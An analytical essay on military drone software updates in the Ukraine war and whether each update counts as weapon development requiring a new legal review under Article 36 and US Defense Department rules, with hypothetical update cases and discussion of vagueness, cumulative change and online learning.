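Drone video is of limited use for training a recognition model until people have labelled it. Engineers first pick out still frames, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and annotators then mark the vehicles in them. The engineers need to set aside whole flights for testing, because scattered frames would be near-copies of the training frames and would inflate the model's score.

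NORDA trained the AI version of Underdog mostly on real combat data. It used two Ukrainian collections, Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs, and its own field recordings. It also used a small share of synthetic data.

In March 2026, Ukraine's cabinet adopted a resolution that lets foreign partners and Ukrainian companies train AI models on the country's battlefield data. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* reported millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights. The German broadcaster DW reported more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes arriving every day. In return, Ukraine hopes to get better AI tools for its own forces.

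Labelling probably limits how much of this footage anyone can use. Two million hours of video, sampled at one frame per second, would give 7.2 billion images. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov spoke of "millions" of annotated images, and even ten million would be one in 720. Disguise makes the shortage worse, because annotators can't label a well-disguised vehicle until somebody has found it in another way.

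Accounts differ on what the partners receive. Fedorov said that they could train models on the platform without Ukraine giving away sensitive data, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), while DW described direct access to the footage. A company that trains on the platform might leave with only the trained model's weights, whereas one that can copy the footage could keep retraining models for years, for weapons that Ukraine has never seen.

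Since January 2026, manufacturers in a Ukrainian bonus programme have been able to see live combat results for their own products on Brave1 Market, an online marketplace for military equipment, according to ArmyInform's *Real-Time feedback*. The results include the number of hits and the product's rank. A company would see a sudden fall in hits within days, but its engineers would still have to ask crews whether jamming, disguise or bad weather had caused it.

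### What the effectiveness figures measure

There are several figures on how well drones with newer software perform. The only official one comes from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and Litnarovych reports it in *Ukraine’s Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%*.

| Figure | What it describes | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 times higher | Mission success with TFL-1 | The Fourth Law |
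| About 80% | Hit rate of The Fourth Law's own drone | Ukraine's Arms Monitor, without a source |
| 93% | "Mission effectiveness" of Underdog 0.8 in over 1,000 combat reports | NORDA Dynamics |
| From 4% to 33% | Share of damage to the enemy credited to unmanned systems | Commander-in-chief Syrskyi |

The first two figures are consistent if ordinary drones hit their targets 20 to 40 percent of the time, but that doesn't confirm either one, and both may come from the same company. Neither comes with the number of missions or the results of similar crews flying drones without the module. Brigades may give the modules to their best pilots, which would make the benefit look larger than it is, or save them for the hardest targets, which would make it look smaller.

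NORDA's 93 percent figure draws on more than a thousand reports, but its meaning depends on what the company counted as a mission. A drone that crashes before its pilot has selected a target never uses terminal guidance. Excluding such flights would be fair in a test of the guidance, but it would make the weapon as a whole look more reliable than it is. A Ukrainian serviceman with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor in 2025 that terminal guidance sometimes worked adequately, but that a gust near the ground could carry a drone off course and the software could not start a second pass on its own. He had not seen such systems in wide use. This is one soldier's view, and it predates version 0.8.

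Syrskyi's figure measures drones' share of total damage, not their hit rate, despite the headline. That share rises when an army flies more drones or fires fewer shells, even if each drone performs as before. Ukraine built an estimated four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and was on course for five to six million in 2026, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*.

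Results from a single trial can also differ greatly from everyday performance. In a test reported in November 2026, a ground robot drove itself along more than 90 percent of a supply route in combat conditions, following a 3D map made beforehand. InternetUA added that AI can currently handle an average of 20 to 30 percent of typical routes.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of an update. Measuring that would require the same crews to fly the old and new versions in the same weeks against the same jamming. The evidence that software changes every few weeks is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much each change helps.

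### Where hardware and supply set the pace

Some of the most important changes in the war were to hardware. In 2024 drones appeared that are connected to the pilot by a fibre-optic cable, so they have no radio link to jam. Kostiuk and colleagues' claim that these drones made the jamming race obsolete seems too strong, since they also call electronic warfare a continuing contest, and Russian groups were still revising their radio software in 2025. But for the crews who had cable drones, the new hardware solved a problem that programmers had been trying to solve with repeated software updates.

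Range also depends mostly on hardware. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian forces were using cheap fixed-wing drones as carriers and radio relays for smaller drones, which extended the smaller drones' reach beyond 25 kilometres. DevDroid used hardware changes to more than double the distance its robots can travel, and it makes major changes of this kind only about twice a year.

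Who gets new software also depends on supply. Horowitz and colleagues quote a description of Ukrainian products going from prototype to the front "within weeks", but they also estimate that Ukraine has $25 billion to $40 billion of production capacity it can't use for lack of money. Chinese parts went into nearly all Ukrainian drones in the first year of the war and still accounted for around 38 percent in 2025. Russia also depends on foreign parts. According to CSIS, more than half of the AI-related components that investigators recovered from Russian drones came from US-based companies, despite sanctions.

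Equipment is also spread unevenly across Ukrainian units, so many soldiers have never worked with some of these systems. However quickly NORDA finishes the next version of Underdog, a brigade without Underdog modules doesn't benefit from it.

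## When does an update count as developing a weapon?

NORDA Dynamics could sell every planned version of Underdog under one name, including the one that needs no operator. Brigades that already use the module might receive the later versions as updates. A rule against "developing weapons" can cover work on those versions only if there is a way to recognise development after a weapon enters service.

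### Six updates and five tests

An assessor could decide whether an update counts as development by the official stage of the weapon's programme, the size of the update, the function it affects, how it changes the weapon's effects or targets, or how it changes human control. The table applies these tests to the six updates to the small attack drone. "Yes" means that the update counts as development. The table assumes that the drone's programme is officially in its operation stage and that the size test treats any change of more than 1,000 lines of code as development.

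| Update | Official stage | Size | Function touched | Effects or targets | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Security patch | No | Yes, if it is a long one | Usually no | No | No |
| B. New radio settings against jamming | No | No | Disputable | Disputable | No |
| C. Fix for a timing fault that causes misses | No | No | Yes | Disputable | No |
| D. Retraining to recognise disguised tanks | No | Depends on whether weights count | Yes | Disputable | No |
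| E. Adding a new class of target | No | Depends on whether weights count | Yes | Yes | No |
| F. Removing the operator's confirmation | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The official stage gives the same answer for all six updates because it describes the programme, not the individual change. If the drone's software were on the Software Acquisition Pathway, whose execution phase is a loop, every "no" in that column could become a "yes", even for the security patch, although the programmers would be writing the same code. Budget labels are no better a guide. Draft budget language for 2021, in a document from the Naval Postgraduate School, let certain software pilot programmes spend research money on development, procurement, production, modification, operation and maintenance.

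Size is a poor guide because a tiny change can have large consequences. Suppose the drone asks its operator to confirm an attack and waits ten seconds for an answer. One value in the code is set to "hold", so the drone doesn't attack without a person's approval. If a programmer changes that value to "attack", the drone strikes unless somebody objects in time. By contrast, engineers might rewrite all 40,000 lines of the guidance program in a newer programming language and check that the drone still aims exactly where it did before. The rewrite far exceeds the 1,000-line threshold but doesn't change the danger to anyone on the ground. Retraining (update D) might change no lines of code but nearly all of the ten million weights in the recognition model, so its size depends on whether lines or weights are counted.

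The function test works better. It picks out updates C to F, and programmers can usually apply it before they start because they know which part of the software they will change. But it also counts the harmless rewrite as development, and some functions are hard to classify. For example, a radio link sounds like a supporting function, but if the pilot steers by video until impact, the link carries the commands that aim the drone.

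The function test can also miss a change that comes from connecting two systems. An army could link the drone's video to a separate target-ranking program without changing the targeting code of either. A post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva raises this problem for legal reviews, where it is unclear whether existing systems combined in a new way count as "new", and a state could avoid a review by saying they don't.

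A test based on effects or targets is closer to what people worry about, but the answer depends on what the update is compared with. The timing fix lets the drone hit trucks that the previous version missed, which is a new effect compared with that version but not compared with the specification, because the designers always intended the drone to hit them. Update D raises a similar question about what counts as a new target. The drone could already attack tanks, so the class of target is the same, but it can now attack particular tanks that it couldn't attack the day before.

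Lawyers and engineers at a symposium in May 2025 discussed a case like update D, in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks, the other side's sensors stopped recognising them, and a software update followed. McKee and Colclough wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that such updates may have to happen within hours. They did not say when this kind of retraining needs a new legal review, but suggested that the US Army define a substantial modification more strictly. Retraining can also, in practice, add targets that nobody intended, such as hay bales under tarpaulin that the new model mistakes for tanks.

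The effects test misses update F, which removes the confirmation step, because the drone still has the same range and explosive charge and looks for the same vehicles. The function test and the human-control test both detect the change. However, the human-control test misses update E, because the operator still approves each attack on the new class of target.

Fury, a drone aircraft that the American company Anduril unveiled in 2025, shows how small the difference between the two sides of update F might be. In *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (Lieber Institute, 2025), F. Khachatryan wrote that Fury's AI already selects and prioritises targets and that a single update could let it attack with minimal human input. The article describes the existing arrangement in two ways, which match the "attack" and "hold" settings in the example above. In one passage, the machine can attack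 unless the supervising pilot vetoes it. In another, a person has to authorise each attack. Khachatryan also warned that a routine update could turn an aircraft fitted for electronic warfare into a strike platform overnight. This overstates what software can do, since somebody would still have to load the munitions.

The function test is the only single test that covers both E and F, but it also covers the harmless rewrite. An assessor who counts any update that changes either the targets or human control will include both E and F and exclude the rewrite and the security patch. Updates B, C and D remain open to argument.

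### How the SM-6 missile gained a new kind of target

The SM-6, a Raytheon missile that US Navy ships carry, went through a change like update E. According to Raytheon's *One missile, many missions* (2016), the missile's first mission, in 2013, was to defend ships against aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. In 2015 it showed it could stop ballistic missiles in their final phase of flight, and in 2016 it engaged its first surface target. Raytheon attributes the added missions to software upgrades alone and says one hardware configuration performs all three.

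Announcing the change to reporters in February 2016, Defense Secretary Ash Carter said, "We are going to create a brand-new capability," as reported in USNI News' *SECDEF Carter Confirms Navy Developing Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile for Cruisers, Destroyers* (2016). The modified missile would be able to hit enemy ships more than 200 nautical miles away. A rule that covered only work done before a weapon enters service would have missed this change, even though Carter regarded the result as new. Raytheon doesn't say how much code its engineers changed, so outsiders can't apply the size test. The effects test is easy to apply, because the change turned a defensive missile into one that could also sink or damage ships.

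In its report for 2018, the Pentagon's operational testing office wrote that the Navy had upgraded the SM-6 to attack surface targets but had not yet operationally tested it in that role (DOT&E, 2018).

### Small changes that add up

Almost every update to a weapon function changes performance a little, so any test based on effects needs a threshold. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) proposes that a weapon needs a new national legal review if a change alters its mission or purpose, or significantly alters its performance. Under this test, an artillery round modified to scatter submunitions would need a new review, but a round that modestly increases a howitzer's range might not.

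That is reasonable for one modest increase, but software can bring a modest increase every two weeks. Suppose a drone has a range of 10 kilometres, a change of more than 10 percent triggers a review, and each of ten releases adds 8 percent to the range of the one before:

After one release: 10 km × 1.08 = 10.8 km

After two releases: 10 km × 1.08² ≈ 11.7 km

After ten releases: 10 km × 1.08¹⁰ ≈ 21.6 km

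If assessors compare each release with the previous one, they see a change of 8 percent every time and never hold a review, even though the range has grown to about 2.16 times the original. Comparing each release with the original version triggers a review at the second release, when the range is 16.6 percent above the original.

They then have to decide whether to move the baseline, and the number of reviews depends heavily on the answer.

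| Rule for the baseline | Releases that trigger a review |
|---|---|
| It moves with every release | None |
| It moves only after a review | The 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th |
| It never moves | Every release from the 2nd to the 10th |

If the baseline never moves, every release after the drone passes 11 kilometres triggers another review, even one that adds nothing to its range. Moving the baseline after each review avoids this and still guarantees that somebody looks at the growth. But each of the five reviewers sees an increase of only 16.6 percent and can approve it for the same reasons as the last one. If they all do, the range still more than doubles.

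Philosophers have a puzzle with the same structure. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that gives electric shocks, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up brings $10,000 and an increase in pain too small to notice, so taking the next step always seems sensible. At 1,000 the person would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Quinn's solution is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the person doesn't need an exact stopping point but must judge the whole series, not only the next step.

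Both ideas work for weapons. Reviewers could see the total change since the original version as well as the change since the last review, following Tenenbaum and Raffman. They could also set an outer limit before the updates begin, as Quinn would. If the limit were 50 percent above the original range, the sixth release, at 15.9 kilometres, would exceed it and need a decision from someone more senior. An outer limit is easier to enforce, because reviewers under wartime pressure will find it hard to say that a particular increase goes too far.

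Software alone probably can't double a battery-powered drone's range, but it can change other quantities by more, such as the ten-second wait for the operator. If each of ten releases shortens that wait by 8 percent, it falls to about 4.3 seconds, and the operator may no longer have time to study the picture. Nobody has removed the confirmation step, so no single release looks like update F.

The choice of measure matters as much as the baseline. Suppose the old recognition model found 300 tanks in a thousand test pictures and raised six false alarms, and the retrained one finds 315 tanks and raises ten. Tank detections have risen by 5 percent, below the threshold, but false alarms have risen by 67 percent, far above it. A company that picks its measure after seeing these results can avoid a review. Some changes can't be measured usefully as a percentage. Adding one class of target to a list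 of one is a 100 percent increase, and adding one to a list of a hundred is a 1 percent increase, but the change could be equally serious in both cases, for example if the new class is ambulances.

Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the measures before the tests. This is difficult because the developer knows the most. Pump Court Chambers notes that the evidence a state's reviewers need is in the developer's software design, training data decisions and test results. The reviewers should also decide when the baseline moves. If a developer can move it by issuing a release, it can make the threshold meaningless by issuing small releases often.

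### Does continuous development make the distinction empty?

A more radical view is that these tests are pointless because there is nothing for them to find. The argument has three premises:

1. Programmers keep changing a weapon's software for as long as armed forces use the weapon.
2. No sharp line separates the changes that develop the weapon from those that only keep it in use.
3. A distinction without a sharp line is empty.

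The distinction between developing a weapon and using it is therefore meaningless, and a ban on development covers either everything or nothing.

Parts of this argument appear in official documents. Department of Defense concept papers (2019) say that the commercial software industry draws no clear line between development, procurement and sustainment. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB Appropriations Subgroup Report* (2019) goes further, calling it "meaningless" to sort continuous software work into research, procurement and maintenance because software is never done. Federal News Network's *Pentagon promises to get to work on software acquisition overhaul* reported that the board wanted Congress to drop these categories when it funds software.

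The board's argument about funding is persuasive. A programmer who fixes a fault in the morning and adds a new function in the afternoon shouldn't need two budgets. But the two tasks can still have different results when they share a budget, a team and a pipeline, and it is possible to distinguish them even when updates are continuous.

The first premise is true enough for many weapons. The second resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out as a chain of steps. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Enough of these steps lead to the absurd conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap.

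The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never changes that, then a single grain is a heap. With the same reasoning, someone can start from a security patch and conclude that no update is development, or start from an update that adds a new class of target and conclude that every update is. Because the reasoning leads equally well to opposite conclusions, it can't support either of them.

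Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the heap argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where it is. Defenders of the epistemic theory hold that a sharp line exists but that we can't find out where. Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and that a statement is true if it is true for all of them. On their view, adding a new class of target counts as development wherever the line is sensibly drawn, and a routine security patch never does. Update D is a borderline case because it counts as development under some of these lines but not others.

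Defenders of the epistemic theory therefore deny the second premise, that no single line is the correct one. Supervaluationists can accept that premise, but they deny the third, that the lack of a single correct line makes the distinction empty. Ordinary experience also counts against the third premise. Nobody can name the exact moment when day turns into night, and twilight is not clearly either, but noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Edmund Burke wrote in 1770 that "light and darkness are upon the whole tolerably distinguishable", in a passage that Claremont McKenna College reproduces.

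The second premise is weaker than it looks, even if the epistemic theory is wrong. A heap argument needs a series of small steps along a single scale, such as the number of grains. A drone's range and its share of correct detections can both grow this way. Removing the operator's confirmation is different, because a person either has to approve the attack or doesn't. Updates can therefore be continuous in time and still differ sharply in what they do.

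A defender of the argument could reply that rules need more precision than conversation does, because somebody has to decide the borderline cases. Asgeirsson recounts an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. The law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time", and a row of otherwise identical defendants have each waited one day longer than the last. At some point in the row, a court has to dismiss one case and allow the one before it, although a single day makes no real difference. Endicott accepts that this is arbitrary, but a precise rule can be arbitrary too, he argues, if its cut-off has little to do with the reasons for the law. The 10 percent threshold has this problem, because it treats an increase of 9.9 percent differently from one of 10.1 percent and does not cover who approves an attack.

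Much of the trouble with the word "develop" comes from ambiguity rather than vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes vague words from ambiguous ones, which have more than one meaning. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by stating which meaning was intended, but that doesn't settle a borderline case. The Patriot's timing fix showed that "develop" is ambiguous, and a rule's drafters can state in one sentence that it covers any work that changes what a weapon can do. Some vagueness will remain in cases such as updates C and D, but far less than the argument suggests.

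The argument is still correct that when the same team uses the same tools to patch, repair and extend a weapon already in service, the name of the stage no longer shows what a given task does. A request labeled "sustainment" could be for any of the six updates, so an assessor has to look at the task itself to find out which.

### Maintenance, operation and changes by users

The same work can be both maintenance and development, because "maintenance" usually describes a task's purpose and "development" describes its result. The Patriot's timing fix was both. The two are even harder to separate when a model is retrained against new camouflage, because the only way to keep the drone's hit rate from falling is to change what the model recognises. Most security patches, however, are only maintenance.

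Operation overlaps with development less often. GAO explained that Patriot crews in the Gulf War used the software to select which types of object to intercept, such as planes, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles. Choosing from such a list is operation, while adding a new type to it is development. The two merge in a system that keeps learning in service, because each mission changes how it behaves on the next. A crew can also change how a weapon is used without updating it. Pump Court Chambers notes that using the same system against a different class of target can raise the legal questions again. That change may be serious, but it isn't development, so a rule about development won't cover it.

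Changes made by users can fully count as development. The Lieber Institute's article on field-modified weapons describes how Ukrainian soldiers turned ordinary hand grenades into small bombs for commercial drones. In one version, they put the grenade in a plastic fishing-bait container and set the fuse to go off on impact. In others, they added 3D-printed tail fins. The drone was not a weapon when the army bought it, so there was no earlier weapon to maintain. Soldiers did the design work near the front and shared it with other units in chat groups, outside any formal development process.

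Other changes by users are much smaller. Making a firearm more durable, an example from the same article, barely changes its purpose or performance. A soldier who loads a volunteer group's finished firmware from a laptop installs an update without developing anything. If the soldier then edits that firmware so that the drone picks its own targets, the edit is weapon development, even if the soldier's unit has no official programmers and the drone has been in service for a year.

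## Must a weapon be legally reviewed again after an update?

In a legal review, lawyers check whether armed forces can lawfully use a new or changed weapon. A soldier who edits a drone's firmware so that the drone picks its own targets may make a lawful weapon unlawful. Most lawyers agree that a large enough change to a weapon in service calls for another review, but they disagree about how large the change must be. Some want reviews to continue for as long as forces use the weapon.

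### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any of these.

The rule covers "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) says a means of warfare is usually equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He includes Lavender, an Israeli program that marks people as possible bombing targets, even though officers make the final decision. He excludes programs that only map terrain or help a ship navigate. A method is a general way of using weapons, such as attacking with swarms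 of drones. An army may therefore have to review a change to the network that assigns targets, even if the drones themselves haven't changed.

Reviewers first look for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If they find none, they apply general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and the ban on attacks that aren't directed at a military target. They consider the weapon's normal use, not its possible misuse. Reviews can end a programme. Khachatryan wrote in his Lieber Institute article on Anduril's Fury that the US Army cancelled an anti-personnel laser in the 1990s after reviewers judged it incompatible with the ban on unnecessary suffering.

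More often, reviewers approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and tell commanders when not to use it. These conditions depend on how well the software performed in tests, so an update can make them unnecessary or too weak.

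More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but both review weapons anyway. Some lawyers, including those of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also find a duty to review weapons in the first article of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. Buchan agrees that the article requires a check before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but he considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, which applies from the study stage and covers all international law that binds the state.

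Article 36 binds states, not companies, though a state's duty extends to research it pays a company to do. A state that buys a foreign weapon must conduct its own review and can't rely on the seller's.

Compliance with the review requirement is poor. Fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 article cited by Buchan. States also tend to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders, including a company whose AI model wrote part of an update, usually can't find out whether the weapon was reviewed again.

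### When a modified weapon becomes "new"

The four stages named in Article 36 end with adoption, when a weapon enters service, and don't include maintenance or operation. Kwik (2025) concludes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, that it is difficult to find in this wording a duty to keep reviewing weapons after adoption.

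Lawyers who want updates reviewed rely on the word "new" instead. If a change is large enough, they treat the modified weapon as a new one that the state is developing and adopting again. The stages then start over, however long the original has been in service. On this reading, whether an update needs review depends on the size of the change, but the protocol doesn't define "new".

Buchan argues that a weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change. A state would need to review a program that passively defends military networks if it gained the ability to pursue attackers into their own networks, but not a drone that engineers made smaller and lighter to save fuel. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, similarly distinguishes "significant" changes from "minor" ones that don't alter a tool's operational effects.

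Others call for a new review after smaller changes. Britain's defence ministry said in 2016 that it reviews a system again after "any change" in its use or capability. A 2006 ICRC guide applies to weapons whose function has changed and to any weapon modified after passing a review, and it sets no minimum size for the modification. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service.

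If a drone's makers release an update every two weeks, the British wording could require a review each time, while Buchan's could require none for a year. Buchan concludes that states don't have to review AI weapons continuously, because only a material change requires a new review. But his test has the baseline problem described earlier, since each change in a long series may be immaterial on its own.

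A weapon can also need another review even if nobody has updated it. Buchan argues that a state must review its weapons again if its legal obligations change, for instance when it joins a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

### American rules on modified weapons

The United States does not accept that Article 36 binds countries outside the protocol. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy and began doing so before the protocol existed. McKee and Colclough, two US Army lawyers, summarise the rules in their Lieber Institute article on legal reviews on the front line.

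The Pentagon's Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Under Army Regulation 27-53, if soldiers alter a weapon in service and substantially change its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer holds. The National Security Law Division, an office under the Army's most senior lawyer, must then review the weapon again.

The regulation applies based on a change's results rather than the programme's stage, so it would apply equally to a new drone and one that has been in service for ten years. It also covers changes made by soldiers. Its weakness is that "substantially" is hard to define. Khachatryan's view is simpler, that each major software build reopens the question of legality, but "major" is no easier to define.

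Directive 3000.09 adds a separate policy check for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement once somebody has activated them. Senior officials have to approve many of these weapons in addition to the lawyers. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the January 2023 edition, and Kwik quotes its clause on modified weapons. An earlier approval does not cover a variant if any of the following differ so much that they fall outside what the officials approved:

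- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which forces intend to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from the enemy.

The variant then needs a new senior review before its "formal development" and another before fielding, so the directive treats a large enough change to an existing weapon as a separate development project. The last item on the list is unusual because it concerns the enemy's behaviour. If the enemy starts disguising its tanks, both the software and the grounds for the original approval have changed.

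Retesting has a lower threshold. In a 2020 summary of the rule, which Kwik also quotes, Sayler wrote that "any changes to the system's operating state" would mean testing and evaluating the system again. In engineering, an operating state is usually a mode such as searching, tracking or waiting for the operator. Removing the confirmation step eliminates one of these modes, so it clearly requires new tests. Retraining the recognition model leaves all the modes in place but may change what the drone does in them. A narrow reading of "operating state" would therefore exempt one of the updates that most need testing.

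These rules may already have changed. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June that ordered a new edition within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, but the deadline fell on 3 September. Anyone relying on the 2023 clause, including OpenAI, whose Pentagon contract cites the directive, needs to check which edition is in force.

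The new edition could go in either direction. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as a way to speed up the adoption of AI and to ensure that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether 90 days left enough time to analyse how the changes might endanger American troops, for example through friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might trigger such accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

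### Tyres on tanks

In the scenario from the May 2025 symposium, the enemy disguised its tanks with tyres. Once engineers have retrained the recognition software, the enemy can try another disguise. The question for the lawyers was whether each new version of the software needs a legal review, and who could complete one before the enemy changes its disguise again.

McKee and Colclough think the Army's system would fail this test. They call the central office a "single point of failure" that can't keep pace with changes at the front, and offer three remedies.

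Their first proposal is to let lawyers in the units start the reviews. A brigade's lawyer would write a preliminary review while soldiers are still experimenting with the weapon, and final approval would move up the legal chain as the weapon matures. In a declared combat operation, lower levels could receive more authority to approve weapons themselves.

The second is to delegate some kinds of review to theatre headquarters, which are each in charge of a whole region. In one version, experts review the base system once and the theatre's lawyers then review modifications to it. This would accompany the stricter definition of a substantial modification that McKee and Colclough also want.

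Their third remedy would keep the work in Washington but speed it up. A small board in the National Security Law Division would set priorities and handle urgent cases first, and AI tools would sort the incoming requests.

Buchan raises the main objection to delegation, although he does not discuss these proposals. He accepts that Article 36 allows a commander with a legal adviser to conduct a review. But reviewers need to understand how engineers trained and tested an AI system, and people on a battlefield may be unable to reach those engineers. Reviewers in the field may also not know enough law, because Article 36 covers human rights and environmental law as well as the laws of war. Buchan suggests that a varied team of experts working away from the front may be the only way to get some answers right. Incentives are also a problem, because a brigade that is losing drones to tyre-covered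 tanks badly wants the new version, and its own lawyer would have to decide whether to approve it.

McKee and Colclough don't answer this objection in detail. They say their proposals would keep the advantages of the present system, and they note that American reviews already go well beyond what the law requires. The proposals would partly address the objection, because preliminary reviews would still go to more senior lawyers and experts would already have examined the base system. These safeguards would help more with legal expertise than with the technical problem, because a retrained model can make mistakes that the base system never made, and a lawyer can't find them by reading the earlier opinion.

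If the AI sorting tool ranks requests by the size of the change, it will give low priority to a change to a single value, even one that turns "hold" into "attack".

Militaries sometimes review cyber weapons quickly and locally. Vestner and Borgesano explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that programmers usually build a cyber weapon for one operation or target and have to modify it often. Ministries therefore conduct formal reviews less often, and advice from the commander's military lawyer may be enough. Germany reviews cyber tools while planning the operation. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts also accepted a legal adviser's opinion in place of a formal review.

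Vestner and Borgesano think the German arrangement could work for AI systems. It fits some of them better than others. A lawyer who clears a cyber tool for one attack on one server can examine that server, but clearing a retrained recognition model means approving it for everywhere the drones will fly. Local review of such a model would be more convincing if the lawyer limited the approval to the area and weeks for which the engineers had test images.

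### Weapons that learn in the field

Every review so far has concerned a specific version of the software. Some systems could keep adjusting their weights from what they encounter in use, which engineers call online learning, so there may be no release for a lawyer to examine. Kwik reports that researchers worry such learning could invalidate a legal review as soon as forces use the weapon. He considers this overstated, because changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally alter how a model behaves, but he agrees that nobody can say exactly when the accumulated changes would require a new review.

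The usual remedy is to freeze the model before it goes into service. Engineers can still collect data and retrain it, but they do so away from the weapon and issue the result as a numbered version that reviewers can examine. The military disadvantage is that a frozen model can't adapt to an enemy's new disguise until the next release. Kwik compares online learning to a spam filter, which works because it keeps adapting to the spammers.

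According to Buchan, if engineers can't show that a system is predictable, reviewers can restrict it to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If those measures don't work, reviewers can refuse to approve it. A good test record alone may not satisfy them, because unless the engineers can explain why the system distinguishes civilians from soldiers, its success in tests may be partly luck.

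Freezing the software doesn't solve the problem of flaws discovered after the review. Kwik imagines a month-long operation in which autonomous drones kill several civilians because a pattern on traditional local clothing confuses the recognition model when the camera sees it from a particular angle. Testers had checked the model on the region's clothing, but not from that angle. Neither the software nor the environment has changed since the review. People have only learned about a flaw that was there from the start, so a rule that requires another review only after a modification wouldn't apply.

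Kwik proposes iterative review, in which reviewers would treat each approval as provisional and keep reviewing the weapon after it enters service. They would collect data from its use instead of waiting for complaints, and change the approval quickly when the data show a problem. For the imagined drones, they might ban flights in regions where people commonly wear such clothing.

Even that would probably take longer than a month, so Kwik also wants commanders to act on early reports. In his example, each platoon sees one or two mistakes and could dismiss them as accidents, but the pattern appears once the platoons pool their reports. One commander might then ground the drones, another might fly them only where there are no local civilians, and a third might use them only against enemy counterattacks. Kwik accepts all three responses but rejects a fourth commander's decision to fly the drones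 whenever nobody in view is wearing distinctive clothes. The reports show only that the drones misidentify local civilians, and it is still a guess that clothing is the cause.

Kwik presents iterative review as good practice and says existing law doesn't require it. Some states already do part of it. Belgium's rules call for a new evaluation when relevant information appears after a review, which should cover the clothing case even though no one has modified the drones. Full iterative review is expensive because a state has to monitor its weapons constantly and pay people to study the data. Kwik suggests that states make manufacturers build in recording functions, which would reduce the cost.

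Buchan's rejection of continuous review therefore doesn't contradict Kwik's proposal, because Buchan is describing what Article 36 requires and Kwik is describing what careful states should do. But few states are known to carry out the basic review, so it is unclear how many would volunteer for a more demanding one. Iterative review also leads to more reviews, because if engineers retrain the model to fix the clothing error, the new version will have unknown mistakes of its own.

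### Weapons assembled from reviewed parts

Modular weapons might escape legal review, according to the Duck of Minerva post. An army could buy an airframe, a missile, a camera and a targeting program that have each passed a review or never needed one, connect them with a software update, and say it has nothing new to review.

The Fury aircraft, for example, can carry the AIM-120 missile, which American lawyers have already reviewed, and much of its flight-control hardware is commercial. Khachatryan nevertheless thinks the aircraft needs a new review, because software that classifies threats and selects targets changes how and when forces use the missile. On this view, the software creates a new method of warfare under Article 36, even though the missile is not new.

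States that follow Article 36 closely have other ways to catch such combinations. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that reviewers must consider a targeting sensor when a state acquires and installs it as part of a missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it.

The criticism is stronger against the American rules, which require reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of means of warfare in general. If a target-ranking program runs on a server and a person passes its suggestions to the drone crews, a lawyer could conclude that the program isn't part of any weapon and needs no review. To close this gap, CSIS argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A change to that software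 could then require a review even when the drones stay the same.

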